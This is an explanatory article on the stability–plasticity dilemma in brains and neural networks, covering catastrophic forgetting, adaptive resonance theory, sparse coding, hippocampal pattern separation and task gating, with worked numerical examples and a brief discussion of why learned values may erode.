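# The stability–plasticity dilemma: how learners keep their values while acquiring new skills

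## What the dilemma is and how learning overwrites what was learned

The stability–plasticity dilemma is the problem of how a learner, whether a brain or a machine, can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Plasticity is the ability to change in response to new experience, and stability is the ability to retain earlier learning while doing so. A learner needs both, but if it stores everything in one set of adjustable connections, increasing one tends to reduce the other.

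Stephen Grossberg, a brain theorist, named the dilemma in 1980. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) gives the example that people can learn to recognize a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of their family. His formulation also includes fast learning. Someone who has seen an exciting film once can recount it in detail afterwards, so the brain cannot keep its memories stable simply by changing very slowly. In his solution, a memory changes only when the incoming pattern matches it well enough.

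Too much plasticity leads to forgetting, and too much stability leads to rigidity, where the learner keeps what it knows but can't learn anything new. The French learning laboratory LEAD notes in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* that research on neural computation has mostly treated the two problems as separate fields. Rigidity can also develop unintentionally. After long training, some networks learn new things less well than a fresh network would, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Forgetting has a simpler mechanism, which can be shown with two numbers.

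### Overwriting with two weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity passes along it. The network stores what it learns in these weights, and many different items share the same weights instead of each having its own.

Take about the smallest network that can show the trouble. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output:

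output = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Suppose the network has already learned that the input (1,1) should produce the output 1. Its weights are w = (0.5, 0.5), and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it gets this item right. Next, it must learn that the input (1,0) should produce 0, but its current output for that input is 0.5.

Learning proceeds by correcting errors. The usual rule takes the error, which is the target minus the output, and moves each weight by

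change in weight = learning rate × error × input on that connection

The learning rate sets the size of the step; let it be 0.5. The error on the new item is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so w1 changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.25. The other weight, w2, stays where it is, because its input is 0. Further steps on the new item alone give this:

| Steps on the new item | w1 | w2 | Output for new item (target 0) | Output for old item (target 1) |
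|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| many | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The old item's output falls from 1 to 0.5, although nothing in the training marked the old answer as wrong. Researchers call this interference. Learning one thing changes the response to another because both use the same connections. In this network, each step shifts the old output by exactly learning rate × error × overlap, where the overlap is the sum of the products of the two inputs, here 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If the overlap were zero, the old item's output would not have changed.

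Two weights are enough to hold both items. The weights w = (0, 1) give 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (1,0), and the same rule reaches them if training alternates between the items. Training on the new item alone stops at (0, 0.5), where the error on that item is zero. To reach (0, 1), w2 would have to rise, but the new item's second input is 0, so training on it never changes w2. Freezing one of the weights does not help either. With w1 frozen, the network cannot learn the new item, and with w2 frozen, it forgets the old one exactly as before.

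Sharing weights also helps networks handle new inputs, by carrying over what they learned from old ones. Before any training on (1,0), for example, the network already answered 0.5 because of the old item, though that answer was wrong. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces forgetting to the same single set of shared weights that lets these networks generalize. A network with a separate weight for every item would forget nothing, but it would have no basis for answering anything new.

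### The first demonstrations

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen documented the problem in 1989 by training a network on simple addition. The network first learned the seventeen "ones" sums, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the seventeen "twos" sums, 2+1 through 2+9 and 1+2 through 9+2. In French's account, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. It is now more often called catastrophic forgetting, which means an abrupt, large loss of earlier learning caused by training on something new.

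Researchers who worked with such networks expected new learning to disturb old learning. McCloskey and Cohen objected that their colleagues had described the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (Ruiz-Garcia, 2021) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen changed many parts of their set-up, but the second task erased the first every time.

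Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same thing in networks that study a series of items and then have to tell them apart from unstudied ones. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. As they learned more, they also often became worse at separating studied items from unstudied ones, whereas people get better at it. French describes the extreme case, in which a network that has learned to reproduce enough patterns will reproduce any pattern, so it cannot tell which ones it has seen before.

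People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Learning the second list damaged their memory of the first, an effect psychologists call retroactive interference, but they could still recall more than half of the first list when their learning of the second had levelled off. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, it lost practically the whole first list before it got a single answer on the second list right.

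In the two-weight network, the damage grows in proportion to how far w1 moves, but in larger networks it can be abrupt. French suspects that this is because larger networks have "weight cliffs", places where a small movement of the weights wrecks earlier learning. His main support is a study by Kolen and Pollack, who found that tiny changes in a small network's starting weights made enormous differences to how long it took to learn. This finding is suggestive, but it concerns the speed of learning and bears only indirectly on forgetting.

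How much forgetting a study finds also depends on how it scores answers. The early studies marked an answer wrong if any output unit was more than 0.5 off target, so their scores were a poor measure of how much old learning remained. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of more severe forgetting.

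The relearning test also makes the contrast between brains and machines less clear. French describes rats that learned to press a lever for food due 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second duration no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if the first learning had left no trace. Rats that had learned both durations during the same period could later switch between them quickly. Since rats can switch quickly, it is reasonable to infer that the first group's original learning was overwritten, though their behavior alone cannot prove it.

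### When forgetting happens and when it does not

The order of presentation affects forgetting in networks too. *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) describes a plain network that had to learn relationships along two social dimensions. The network quickly reached 100% accuracy when trials from both dimensions were mixed, but when the trials came in blocks, one dimension after the other, its performance on the first declined steadily throughout the second block. The network and the material were the same in both cases, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the decline.

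How much a network forgets also depends on how the new material relates to the old. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled what it already knew. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, ran small networks through a series of artificial visual tasks and concluded that forgetting depends on the situation. Similarity in how the tasks looked had different effects from similarity in what they meant.

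Ruiz-Garcia returned to the same sums with a network of sixteen adjustable parameters that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying much as a person does on paper. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then for 2,000 on the twos. Errors on both sets fell in both phases, so practice on the twos also improved performance on the ones. Much of the procedure for addition is already built into the design, so this is not a general cure. Ruiz-Garcia's diagnosis is that McCloskey and Cohen's network failed because it memorized each sum as a separate pattern. In his network, the same settings work for every sum, so the error on a new sum pushes the parameters toward values that also work for the old sums.

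Most learners have no built-in rule for what to keep and what to change. The 2024 review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* says deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually, even when they rival people in other respects.

### Stable connections, stable activity, stable behavior

The word "stable" can describe a learner's connections, its internal activity or its behavior, and one of these can stay the same while the others change. In the two-weight example, we can treat the two products, w1·x1 and w2·x2, as the internal activity. The readout, the part of a system that turns internal activity into a decision or behavior, adds them up. If the weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), both connections change and the internal activity for the old item goes from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, but the response is still 1. By contrast, the training run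 in the table left w2 unchanged but cut the response to the old item in half.

Much the same happens in large networks. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys studies in which a network's learned features drift between runs or phases of training while the main scores look similar.

A network's behavior can also change while its scores stay similar. For the input (0,1), which neither item covers, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5 and the weights (0, 1) give 1. The network's response to that input has doubled, yet it passes both of its tests. For sums, one can add the missing case to the test.

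### Why values are a hard case

A fact is something a learner knows, and a skill is something it can do. A value, as used here, is a lasting disposition to pursue, prefer or refuse certain things across many situations. For example, a nurse knows the maximum dose of a drug (a fact), can find a vein (a skill), and will not hide a mistake from a patient (a value). She could lose the value while keeping all her knowledge and skills, and a pharmacology exam would not detect the loss.

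Values are easy to lose because new tasks seldom test them. Errors on the current task drive learning, so nothing corrected the response to (1,1) as it fell by half, because (1,1) never came up during training. A value that shares connections with a new skill is exposed in the same way. Ruiz-Garcia's adding network also had parameters that training left uncorrected. Two of its sixteen never reached their correct settings, because they matter only when both digits and the carry are 1, as in 3+3, and none of the training sums required that. Those two stayed roughly where they had started, but connections that also serve the new task would have moved.

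Many values also show only in rare situations, such as a chance to cheat unobserved or an order that ought to be refused. McCloskey and Cohen could test their network on all seventeen sums after every few trials. No such list exists for testing honesty, so its loss may go unnoticed for years.

Overwriting does not make every value fragile, because people keep encountering much of what they once learned, as French remarks, and each encounter refreshes it. Someone whose work calls for honesty practices it daily, whether or not anyone grades it. The mechanism alone would lead us to expect such a value to last better than one that matters once in a decade. Whether this is true of people or language models is an empirical question.

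The last difficulty is that some changes in values are improvements. Nine plus one is ten both before and after training, so a falling score on the sums can only be a loss. But a person who sheds a childhood prejudice has also lost an earlier disposition, and a simple measure of forgetting would count that as damage. Grossberg makes a related point about motor learning, where even catastrophic forgetting is a good property because settings that suited an infant's arm would be harmful if the adult body kept them. Motor learning can be checked by whether the hand reaches the cup, but anyone judging whether a change in values was for the better has to use values to do it, and if the learner is the judge, those values may be the ones that changed.

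## Adaptive resonance theory: learning only where input matches memory

In adaptive resonance theory (ART), a network learns by comparing each input with its stored memories, rather than by correcting errors as the two-weight network does. An input changes a stored memory only if the two are similar enough, and an input that resembles no stored memory gets a new category.

Grossberg developed the theory in 1976 to fix an earlier kind of model, competitive learning, in which cells that stand for categories compete to respond to an input and the winner's connections shift toward that input. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory by a Neural Model*, recount his proof that these models learn stably if the inputs are few, or form few clusters, compared with the number of categories, but become unstable under arbitrary input. A run of new inputs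 can pull a category away from what it used to represent. Slowly switching off plasticity would partly help, but people keep learning to recognize things throughout adulthood. Grossberg expanded the theory in the 1980 article that named the dilemma. In 1987 he and Gail Carpenter, his colleague at Boston University, published ART 1, a version for inputs made of zeros and ones.

### One cycle of learning

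An ART network has a layer of feature cells and a layer of category cells. Each category stores a template, which is the set of features it expects. When an input arrives, the network goes through these steps:

1. The input activates its feature cells, which send signals up to the categories.
2. The categories compete, and the one with the strongest response becomes the candidate.
3. The candidate sends its template back down as an expectation. Only features that are in both the input and the template stay active.
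4. A separate novelty detector, the orienting subsystem, checks what share of the input's features is still active. A threshold called vigilance sets the share required.
5. If the share is high enough, the two layers reinforce each other's activity. Grossberg calls this state resonance, and only resonance lasts long enough to change the connections.
6. If the share is too low, the orienting subsystem shuts the candidate off for as long as the input lasts. The next-best category then gets its turn, and if none fits, a blank category takes the input.

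Winning the competition in step 2 is enough to trigger learning in the older models. In ART it only earns a category a test.

Carpenter and Grossberg call the matching mechanism in step 3 the 2/3 Rule. A feature cell becomes fully active only if it receives signals from two of its three sources: the input, the expectation, and a general arousal signal. The arousal signal is on until a category becomes active, so at first every feature of the input registers. The active category then switches the arousal signal off, and only the features shared by the input and the expectation stay active. An expectation alone can prepare a cell to respond but cannot make it fire.

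The network needs both its matching layers and its novelty detector, called the orienting subsystem. Carpenter and Grossberg argued in 1986 that without this subsystem, the rest of the network is either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it endlessly recodes the ones it has.

### The formulas and a worked example

Write x for the input, w for a category's template, x∩w for the features they share, and |x| for the number of features in x. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, give rules for ART 1 that come to this:

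choice = L·|x∩w| / (L − 1 + |w|)

match = |x∩w| / |x|

new template = x∩w

L is a constant greater than 1. The category with the highest choice value becomes the candidate, and it may learn if its match is at least the vigilance, ρ. The choice rule divides by the size of the template, so if two templates share the same number of features with the input, the smaller one has the higher choice value. The match rule divides by the size of the input, so it measures how much of the input the template accounts for. A blank category starts with a template of all ones, so any input matches it fully and becomes its template.

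Fuzzy ART extends this to features with values between 0 and 1 by taking the smaller of the two numbers wherever ART 1 checks whether both have a feature. It also has a learning rate, β:

new template = (1 − β)·w + β·min(x, w)

With β = 1, the template reaches its final value after one presentation of an input, so ART can learn quickly and remain stable, as Grossberg's film example requires.

Suppose a category has the template (1,1,0,0) and the input is (1,0,1,1). They share only the first of the input's three features, so the match is 1/3. At a vigilance of 0.7, the category fails the test and stays unchanged. The network creates a new category with the template (1,0,1,1) and keeps both patterns intact. At a vigilance of 0.3, the category passes and its template shrinks to (1,0,0,0). The network loses the second feature of the old memory and doesn't store the input's last two.

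This assumes that the network tries every existing category before it opens a blank one, as in the survey's general algorithm. In the survey's formulas for ART 1, a blank category competes from the start, and in this example it would win at either threshold.

### How a commitment erodes

At low vigilance, Grossberg writes, many examples shape a shared template by "chipping away at the features which are not in common". Suppose a template and every input have ten features each. The first input shares nine of the template's features, the next shares eight of those nine, and so on. At a vigilance of 0.7 the template can shrink no further than seven features, but at 0.3 it can shrink to three. Each step looks small because the network compares each input with what remains of the template and keeps no copy of the original.

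Testing the old item may not reveal the loss. After the template has shrunk to (1,0,0,0), the old item (1,1,0,0) has a match of 1/2, so it still passes its category's test at a vigilance of 0.3. It would fail only at a vigilance above 1/2, even though half of the memory is gone.

Unlike ordinary overwriting, erosion can only remove features from a template, so what remains is always part of the original. Any input that passes the match test of an eroded template would also have passed the original's test at the same vigilance, so the category becomes vaguer but can't come to represent something else.

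High vigilance does not fully prevent erosion in ART 1. If a category with the template (1,1,0,0) receives the input (1,0,0,0), every feature in the input is also in the template, so the match is 1 and the input passes at any vigilance. The template then shrinks to (1,0,0,0). The original item, (1,1,0,0), now has a match of only 1/2, so at a vigilance of 0.7 it no longer fits the category it founded, and the network has to open another one for it. This happens because unexpected features in the input lower the match, but expected features missing from the input do not.

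Fuzzy ART usually corrects this with complement coding, which represents the absence of each feature as well as its presence. The template (1,1,0,0) becomes (1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1), and the input (1,0,0,0) becomes (1,0,0,0,0,1,1,1). They share three of four active entries, so the match is 3/4, and a category with a vigilance of 0.8 would now reject the input. At 0.7 the category still accepts the input, and its template shrinks to the three shared entries, but the old item matches this smaller template at 3/4 and still passes. In general, with complement coding, β = 1 and constant vigilance, every item that a category has accepted continues to pass its match test.

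ART is a theory of recognition, and its theorems do not cover values. But a value can guide behavior only in situations that the learner recognizes as calling for it. Suppose a nurse will not hide a mistake from a patient, and she recognizes such situations by matching them to a template. Then software she is supervising suggests a wrong dose, which is a new kind of case for her. If her matching threshold is loose, the case counts as one of her mistakes and the old commitment applies, but her idea of a mistake becomes vaguer. If the threshold is strict, her idea of a mistake stays sharp, but the case falls into a new category with no commitment attached yet, so the patient may not hear about the error even though her old commitment is intact.

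### What the theorems guarantee

Carpenter and Grossberg's main result for ART 1, stated in their 1986 paper, is that the network's categories eventually stop changing for any collection of binary inputs, in any order. After that, a familiar input activates its category directly, without a search. They add that the guarantee fails without the 2/3 Rule.

Much of the reason lies in the learning formula. A template of ten features can change at most ten times, because each change permanently removes at least one feature. The survey likewise defines learning as stable if no template returns to an earlier value after changing and an endless stream of inputs produces only finitely many categories. This definition rules out the perpetual recoding that was a problem in competitive learning, but it permits all of the erosion described above.

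So the theorems guarantee that change eventually ends, but not that the final categories are good or that an item keeps its first category while learning continues. They also assume free capacity. Grossberg notes that a network can absorb unfamiliar inputs only until its memory, which the designer can make as large as desired, is full. After that, the network is too rigid to learn an input that fits no existing category.

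The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to every ART network. Bayesian ART, for example, describes each category by a statistical distribution, and its categories can both grow and shrink. The argument for the guarantee relies on templates only losing features, so it doesn't apply there.

Writers sometimes cite a different theorem for the same claim. In *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2021) says that the theorem he and Michael Cohen published in 1983 guarantees stable memories. The theorem proves that activity settles down in a broad class of networks with symmetric connections. Its equations treat the connection strengths as constants, so it shows that a network can settle into a stored pattern, but not whether the pattern survives further learning.

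### The costs

The most obvious drawback of ART is that the number of categories can grow large. Whenever ART protects an old category by rejecting an input, it has to store the input in another one. In the worst case every input gets its own category, and Brito da Silva and colleagues calculate that the running time then grows with the square of the number of inputs. They also note that TD-FALCON, an ART network that learns from rewards, learns faster than comparable networks trained by gradual error correction but needs more neurons. Grossberg replies that in benchmark studies the number of categories has grown reasonably with the complexity of the data. That growth also depends on the vigilance. ART users don't have to decide the number of categories in advance, but they have to set this threshold, which largely determines the number, and Brito da Silva and colleagues concede that it is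 hard to choose.

The categories also depend on the order of inputs. At a vigilance of 0.7, ART 1 forms one category if it receives (1,1,0,0) and then (1,0,0,0). In the reverse order it forms two, because (1,1,0,0) has a match of only 1/2 with the template (1,0,0,0). A second pass through both items removes the difference in this small case, but that doesn't help a learner that receives each input only once. The survey still lists order dependence among the open problems. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) presents one of several variants meant to reduce it.

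Mistakes are hard to undo for the same reason that memories are stable. If a misleading input removes a feature from a template, later training cannot restore it, and the network can only build a better category alongside the damaged one. In self-supervised ARTMAP, one of the variants that learn from labeled examples, each new category keeps its first label permanently, so a mislabeled example leaves a wrong category that later corrections can work around but not relabel. Error-driven learners are easy to correct, but bad examples can corrupt them just as easily.

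Grossberg accepts that brains need both kinds of learning. In his account, the brain learns to recognize objects by matching, but learns to reach and move from mismatches, such as the difference between where the arm is and where it should be. This is one reason he says ART is "not a 'theory of everything'". Engineers have also combined the two in FasBack, a network in the survey that first learns by matching and then adjusts its categories by error correction, partly to limit their number.

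Supervised versions of ART also use errors, but only to determine which memory may change. The change itself still follows the matching rule. Grossberg's example is the letters E and F, which look so alike that a network might put them in one category. If the network answers E when the right answer is F, the error raises the vigilance to just above the current match. The category then fails its test, and the network searches for another.

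### Evidence from brains and perception

Several kinds of experiment provide evidence for ART, including some on speech. When noise replaces a sound in a spoken word, listeners still hear the missing sound if the noise contains the right frequencies, but when silence replaces it, they hear silence. Carpenter and Grossberg take this as a case of the 2/3 Rule, because the listener's expectation strengthens sounds that are in the input but does not create missing ones.

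They also point to the inferotemporal cortex, a region at the side of the brain that helps recognize objects. Some of its cells respond to particular faces and others to broader features, much as ART forms narrow categories at high vigilance and broad ones at low vigilance. In one experiment they cite, monkeys that had to make difficult discriminations adopted a stricter criterion for a match. Grossberg suggests that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that responds to novelty, partly serves as the orienting subsystem. Damage there can cause amnesia, which would fit a network that keeps its old categories but can no longer reset and search for new ones. He has since linked vigilance to acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond and learn.

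These findings fit ART, but most of them concern perception and attention. A listener who fills in a missing sound shows that expectations shape hearing, which many theories could explain. ART's answer to the dilemma depends on a more specific claim, that connections in the brain change only after a match passes a threshold. More direct evidence for that claim would be an experiment in which blocking the match prevented learning even though the input still got through.

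The strongest endorsements come from people close to the theory and are not independent tests of it. Grossberg wrote in 2013 that all its main predictions had received increasing support. In *Admiring the Great Mountain*, an editorial for Grossberg's eightieth birthday, Wunsch (2019) goes further and says that experiments have confirmed all the predictions about its basic mechanisms. Wunsch co-authored the 2019 survey and calls Grossberg one of his most important mentors.

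Acceptance among engineers is easier to see, but it is a different matter, because an algorithm can be useful even if the theory of the brain behind it is wrong. Wunsch mentions a system based on ART 1 that retrieved existing part designs for the Boeing 777, and work on these networks continues, for example in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026).

### Does it solve what backpropagation does not?

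Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers, passes the output error back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Grossberg contrasts the brain, and ART as a model of it, with learning algorithms that can forget catastrophically. Wunsch says outright that ART solves the stability–plasticity dilemma.

In the two-weight problem, the old item (1,1) should produce 1 and the new item (1,0) should produce 0. With complement coding, the old item's template is (1,1,0,0) and the new item becomes (1,0,0,1), so the match is 1/2. If the vigilance is low, the new item falls into the old category and produces the wrong answer, 1. The error raises the vigilance just above 1/2, which rules out the old category, and the new item gets its own category with the answer 0. The old template has not changed, so the old item still produces 1 after training on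 the new item alone. The same training halved the error-correcting network's response to the old item.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because ART could add storage. It finished with two templates of four numbers each, plus two stored answers, while the original network had only two weights. An error-correcting network could also have kept the old item if it had received new weights for the new task. ART's contribution is a rule for deciding, for each input, whether to use new storage or adjust the old.

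Published comparisons provide limited evidence about forgetting. Carpenter and Grossberg report that fuzzy ARTMAP classified points inside and outside a circle with 99.5% accuracy, against 90% for backpropagation. It learned to separate two interlocking spirals in 1 to 5 passes through the data, while backpropagation took 10,000 to 20,000. These are the developers' own benchmarks, and they measure accuracy and speed. Testing the claim about forgetting would require training both kinds of network on one task after another, with equal storage, and then retesting them on the first task.

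Later work supports a more modest version of the claim. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) describes ART algorithms as "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting", and the formulas support this for recognition, as long as there is room for new categories. *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) also reports strong resistance to forgetting in Cobweb/4V, a non-ART system that learns visual concepts one example at a time, without retraining on old material or reserving weights for it. Networks trained with backpropagation do not always forget either, as Ruiz-Garcia's adding network showed.

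ART also relies on its input source to encode items consistently. Carpenter and Grossberg describe a system with a fixed set of feature detectors, so each position in a template always represents the same feature. Deep networks owe much of their power to learning their own features. If such a network supplied ART's inputs and kept training, it would encode old items differently, and they could fail to match their own templates even though the templates had not changed.

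## Keeping memories apart with sparse codes and separate weights

ART prevents interference by controlling which stored memory an input may change. A learner can also prevent it by using different connections for different items, so that training on one item disturbs little of what was learned about another. Brains seem to do this partly with sparse codes, in which only a few neurons respond to each item. Engineers have copied sparse codes and also give each task its own weights.

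### How overlap determines interference

Take a network of N units in which each item activates a random fraction a of them. An item then has aN active units. Each of those has a probability a of also being active for a second item, so the two items share about a²N units. With N = 1000:

| Fraction active (a) | Active units per item | Units shared by two items | Shared units as a percentage of active units |
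|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |

The last column gives the expected interference. In the two-weight example, each step shifted the old item's output by learning rate × error × overlap. If training continues until the new item's error is gone, and active units all have the value 1, the total shift is

error × overlap / number of units active for the new item

The new item (1,0) had one active input and shared it with the old item, so the whole correction of −0.5 carried over. For random items in the larger network, the formula gives error × a²N / aN = error × a. Half of each correction carries over at a = 0.5, and 5% at a = 0.05.

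A sparse code slows interference but doesn't prevent it, because small changes add up. At a = 0.05, training on 100 more items leaves only about 0.6% (0.95^100) of the first item's connections untouched, though some of the changes cancel out.

A code with one unit per item would have no overlap, but 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 items. If each item used 50 of the 1,000 units instead, there would be about 10^85 possible combinations. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that a one-unit code would also be fragile, because an animal with one cell per odor would miss the odor whenever that cell failed to respond. Some overlap also helps the animal treat similar odors alike.

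The calculation assumes random items, but similar experiences produce similar inputs. To keep memories of similar experiences apart, a brain has to make their codes less alike than the inputs. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation.

### Pattern separation in rodents and flies

The dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is the region most closely linked to pattern separation. It receives input from the entorhinal cortex and sends output to CA3, another part of the hippocampus, which is thought to link the parts of a memory together. According to *Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function*, strong inhibition leaves only 1 to 2% of the dentate gyrus's main cells, the granule cells, active. If the active cells were selected at random, the formula would predict a 1 to 2% overlap between two experiences. *Modeling Contextual Modulation of Memory Associations in the Hippocampus* cites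 a 1% overlap between the granule cells active in two contexts, compared with 30% in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus.

Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019), in *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons*, measured separation directly in slices of mouse brain by stimulating the fibers entering the dentate gyrus and recording the granule cells' responses. The outgoing patterns were less alike than the incoming ones, and cells in CA3 increased the difference. But their experiment was about when single cells fire, while the overlap calculation is about which cells fire.

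Gilbert and colleagues damaged the dentate gyrus in rats and tested their memory for a rewarded place. The rats did badly when the alternative was close to that place, but not when it was far away. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* describes this result but disputes the usual interpretation, arguing that memories in CA3 need not interfere even without separation in the dentate gyrus. The experiment tested whether rats confuse two places, so it is only indirect evidence about whether new learning erases old memories.

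Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for odors in the mushroom body, a brain structure involved in learning. One large inhibitory neuron, called APL, keeps activity sparse among the structure's roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* describes a lesion study in which destroying the mushroom body abolished learned aversion to odors but not innate aversion. This result does not show that sparse activity protects learned aversion.

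Recordings show that sparse codes can still overlap when odors are similar. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* reports that this overlap occurs among the cells with the most reliable responses. Less reliable cells distinguish similar odors better, but they help only after extended training. Behavior can change with training in the same way. In *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, flies were trained to avoid odors A and B but not their mixture. After one round of training they treated the mixture like its components, and after five they chose the mixture while still avoiding A and B separately. The paper suggests that APL might produce this shift from generalizing to discriminating.

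### The dispute about humans

Quian Quiroga (2020), in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, argued that the standard theory is contradicted by recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The recordings revealed concept cells, which respond to a particular person, place or object in many forms, such as different photos of Jennifer Aniston and her written and spoken name. If the same cells fire in every memory of a person, those memories overlap.

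Rolls (2021), in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, replied that these recordings did not test the theory. Separation should take place in the dentate gyrus, but the recordings did not compare parts of the hippocampus. The theory also concerns events remembered after one experience, whereas the task often took about six trials to learn. Finally, overlap after learning is expected, because seeing either the person or the place should then bring back the whole memory.

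Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, then tested memories that were designed to overlap. Nine patients learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people. Of 737 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 33 responded to one of the people or places while the patients learned the stories, and only one of those 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same person or place. A statistical decoder using the activity of all the units identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The result is hard to reconcile with separate codes for each episode, but it does not answer two of Rolls's objections, because the patients went through the stories 10 to 15 times and the researchers could not tell which part of the hippocampus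 each electrode was in.

Other groups have reported human neurons that respond to single episodes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that those studies compared learning and recall on only one trial and did not use overlapping memories. The dispute is hard to settle because Rolls asks for memories formed in one trial, while his opponents distrust evidence from one trial.

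Brain scans provide some evidence that people separate similar memories. *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation* describes a study in which the region containing the dentate gyrus and CA3 responded to new images that resembled old ones as if they were completely new. But a novelty detector like ART's orienting subsystem could produce the same response by comparing the new image with the old memory.

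Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a September 2026 preprint, *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*. They recorded 3,506 neurons in 97 patients while the patients judged whether they had seen images before. Some new images were similar enough to old ones to cause false memories. When patients mistook these new images for familiar ones, some neurons still responded differently to them than to old images the patients correctly recognized. These neurons were spread across the brain, so the finding doesn't show that the dentate gyrus does the separating. It is also compatible with Rey's result, since a brain could distinguish two similar pictures while using the same cells for one person in two stories.

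### Sparse codes in artificial networks

French proposed a way to make a network's code sparser in 1991, called activation sharpening. It applies to the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. For each item, the method raises the activity of the most active hidden units and lowers the rest, then adjusts the weights so that the item produces this sharper pattern in future:

most active units: new activity = old activity + α × (1 − old activity)

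other units: new activity = old activity − α × old activity

Suppose two items produce the patterns (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). Sharpening one unit per item with α = 0.5 changes them to (0.8, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25, 0.8). Their overlap, the sum of the products of matching entries, falls from 0.73 to 0.38, and the share of a correction that carries over from one item to the other falls from 95% to 52%.

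Fly-inspired networks use a fixed code instead. Random connections spread each input over many units, only the most active few percent stay on, and learning changes only the connections from those units to the output. Since the random connections never change, old items keep their codes. The network can't learn better features, but *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) reports that fixed random features outperformed features learned with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

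### Gating tested on 100 tasks

In context-dependent gating, a signal that identifies the task turns off a set of units fixed for that task, and training changes only the connections among the rest. If the old task in the two-weight network uses only w2 and the new task uses only w1, training on the old item moves w2 from 0.5 to 1. Training on the new item then moves w1 from 0.5 to 0, and the old answer stays at 1. The weights end at (0, 1), which solves both items. Without the gate, training on the new item could not reach these weights.

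*Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) tested gating on 100 tasks in a row. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled into a new order, which was the same for every image in the task. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and the same ten outputs for every task. For each task, gating turned off a random 80% of the hidden units during training and testing.

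The researchers compared gating with stabilization, which makes a weight harder to change the more it matters to earlier tasks. They also tried telling the network which task it faced while leaving all its units on, and splitting the network into five parts that each handled a fifth of the tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over all 100 tasks at the end of training, with synaptic intelligence as the stabilization method.

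| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% |
| Stabilization alone | 82.3% |
| Stabilization and a task signal | 89.6% |
| Stabilization, a task signal and five separate parts | 93.1% |
| Stabilization and gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone had worked well at first, with 97.1% accuracy after ten tasks. Overlap between tasks helps explain the later decline. Each task uses 20% of the units in each hidden layer, and so 4% of the weights between hidden layers. After ten tasks, about 69% of the first task's weights between these layers are still unused by any other task, but after 100 tasks only about 2% are.

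Stabilization alone makes the weights harder to change as tasks accumulate. Adding gating leaves many weights that earlier tasks have hardly used, and stabilization steers new learning toward them. During the last task, the weights between the hidden layers moved about seven times as far with both methods as with stabilization alone. But when each change was scaled by how much that weight mattered to earlier tasks, the movement was only about one-sixth as large. The combination still reached 90.7% accuracy after 500 tasks, compared with 54.9% for stabilization alone.

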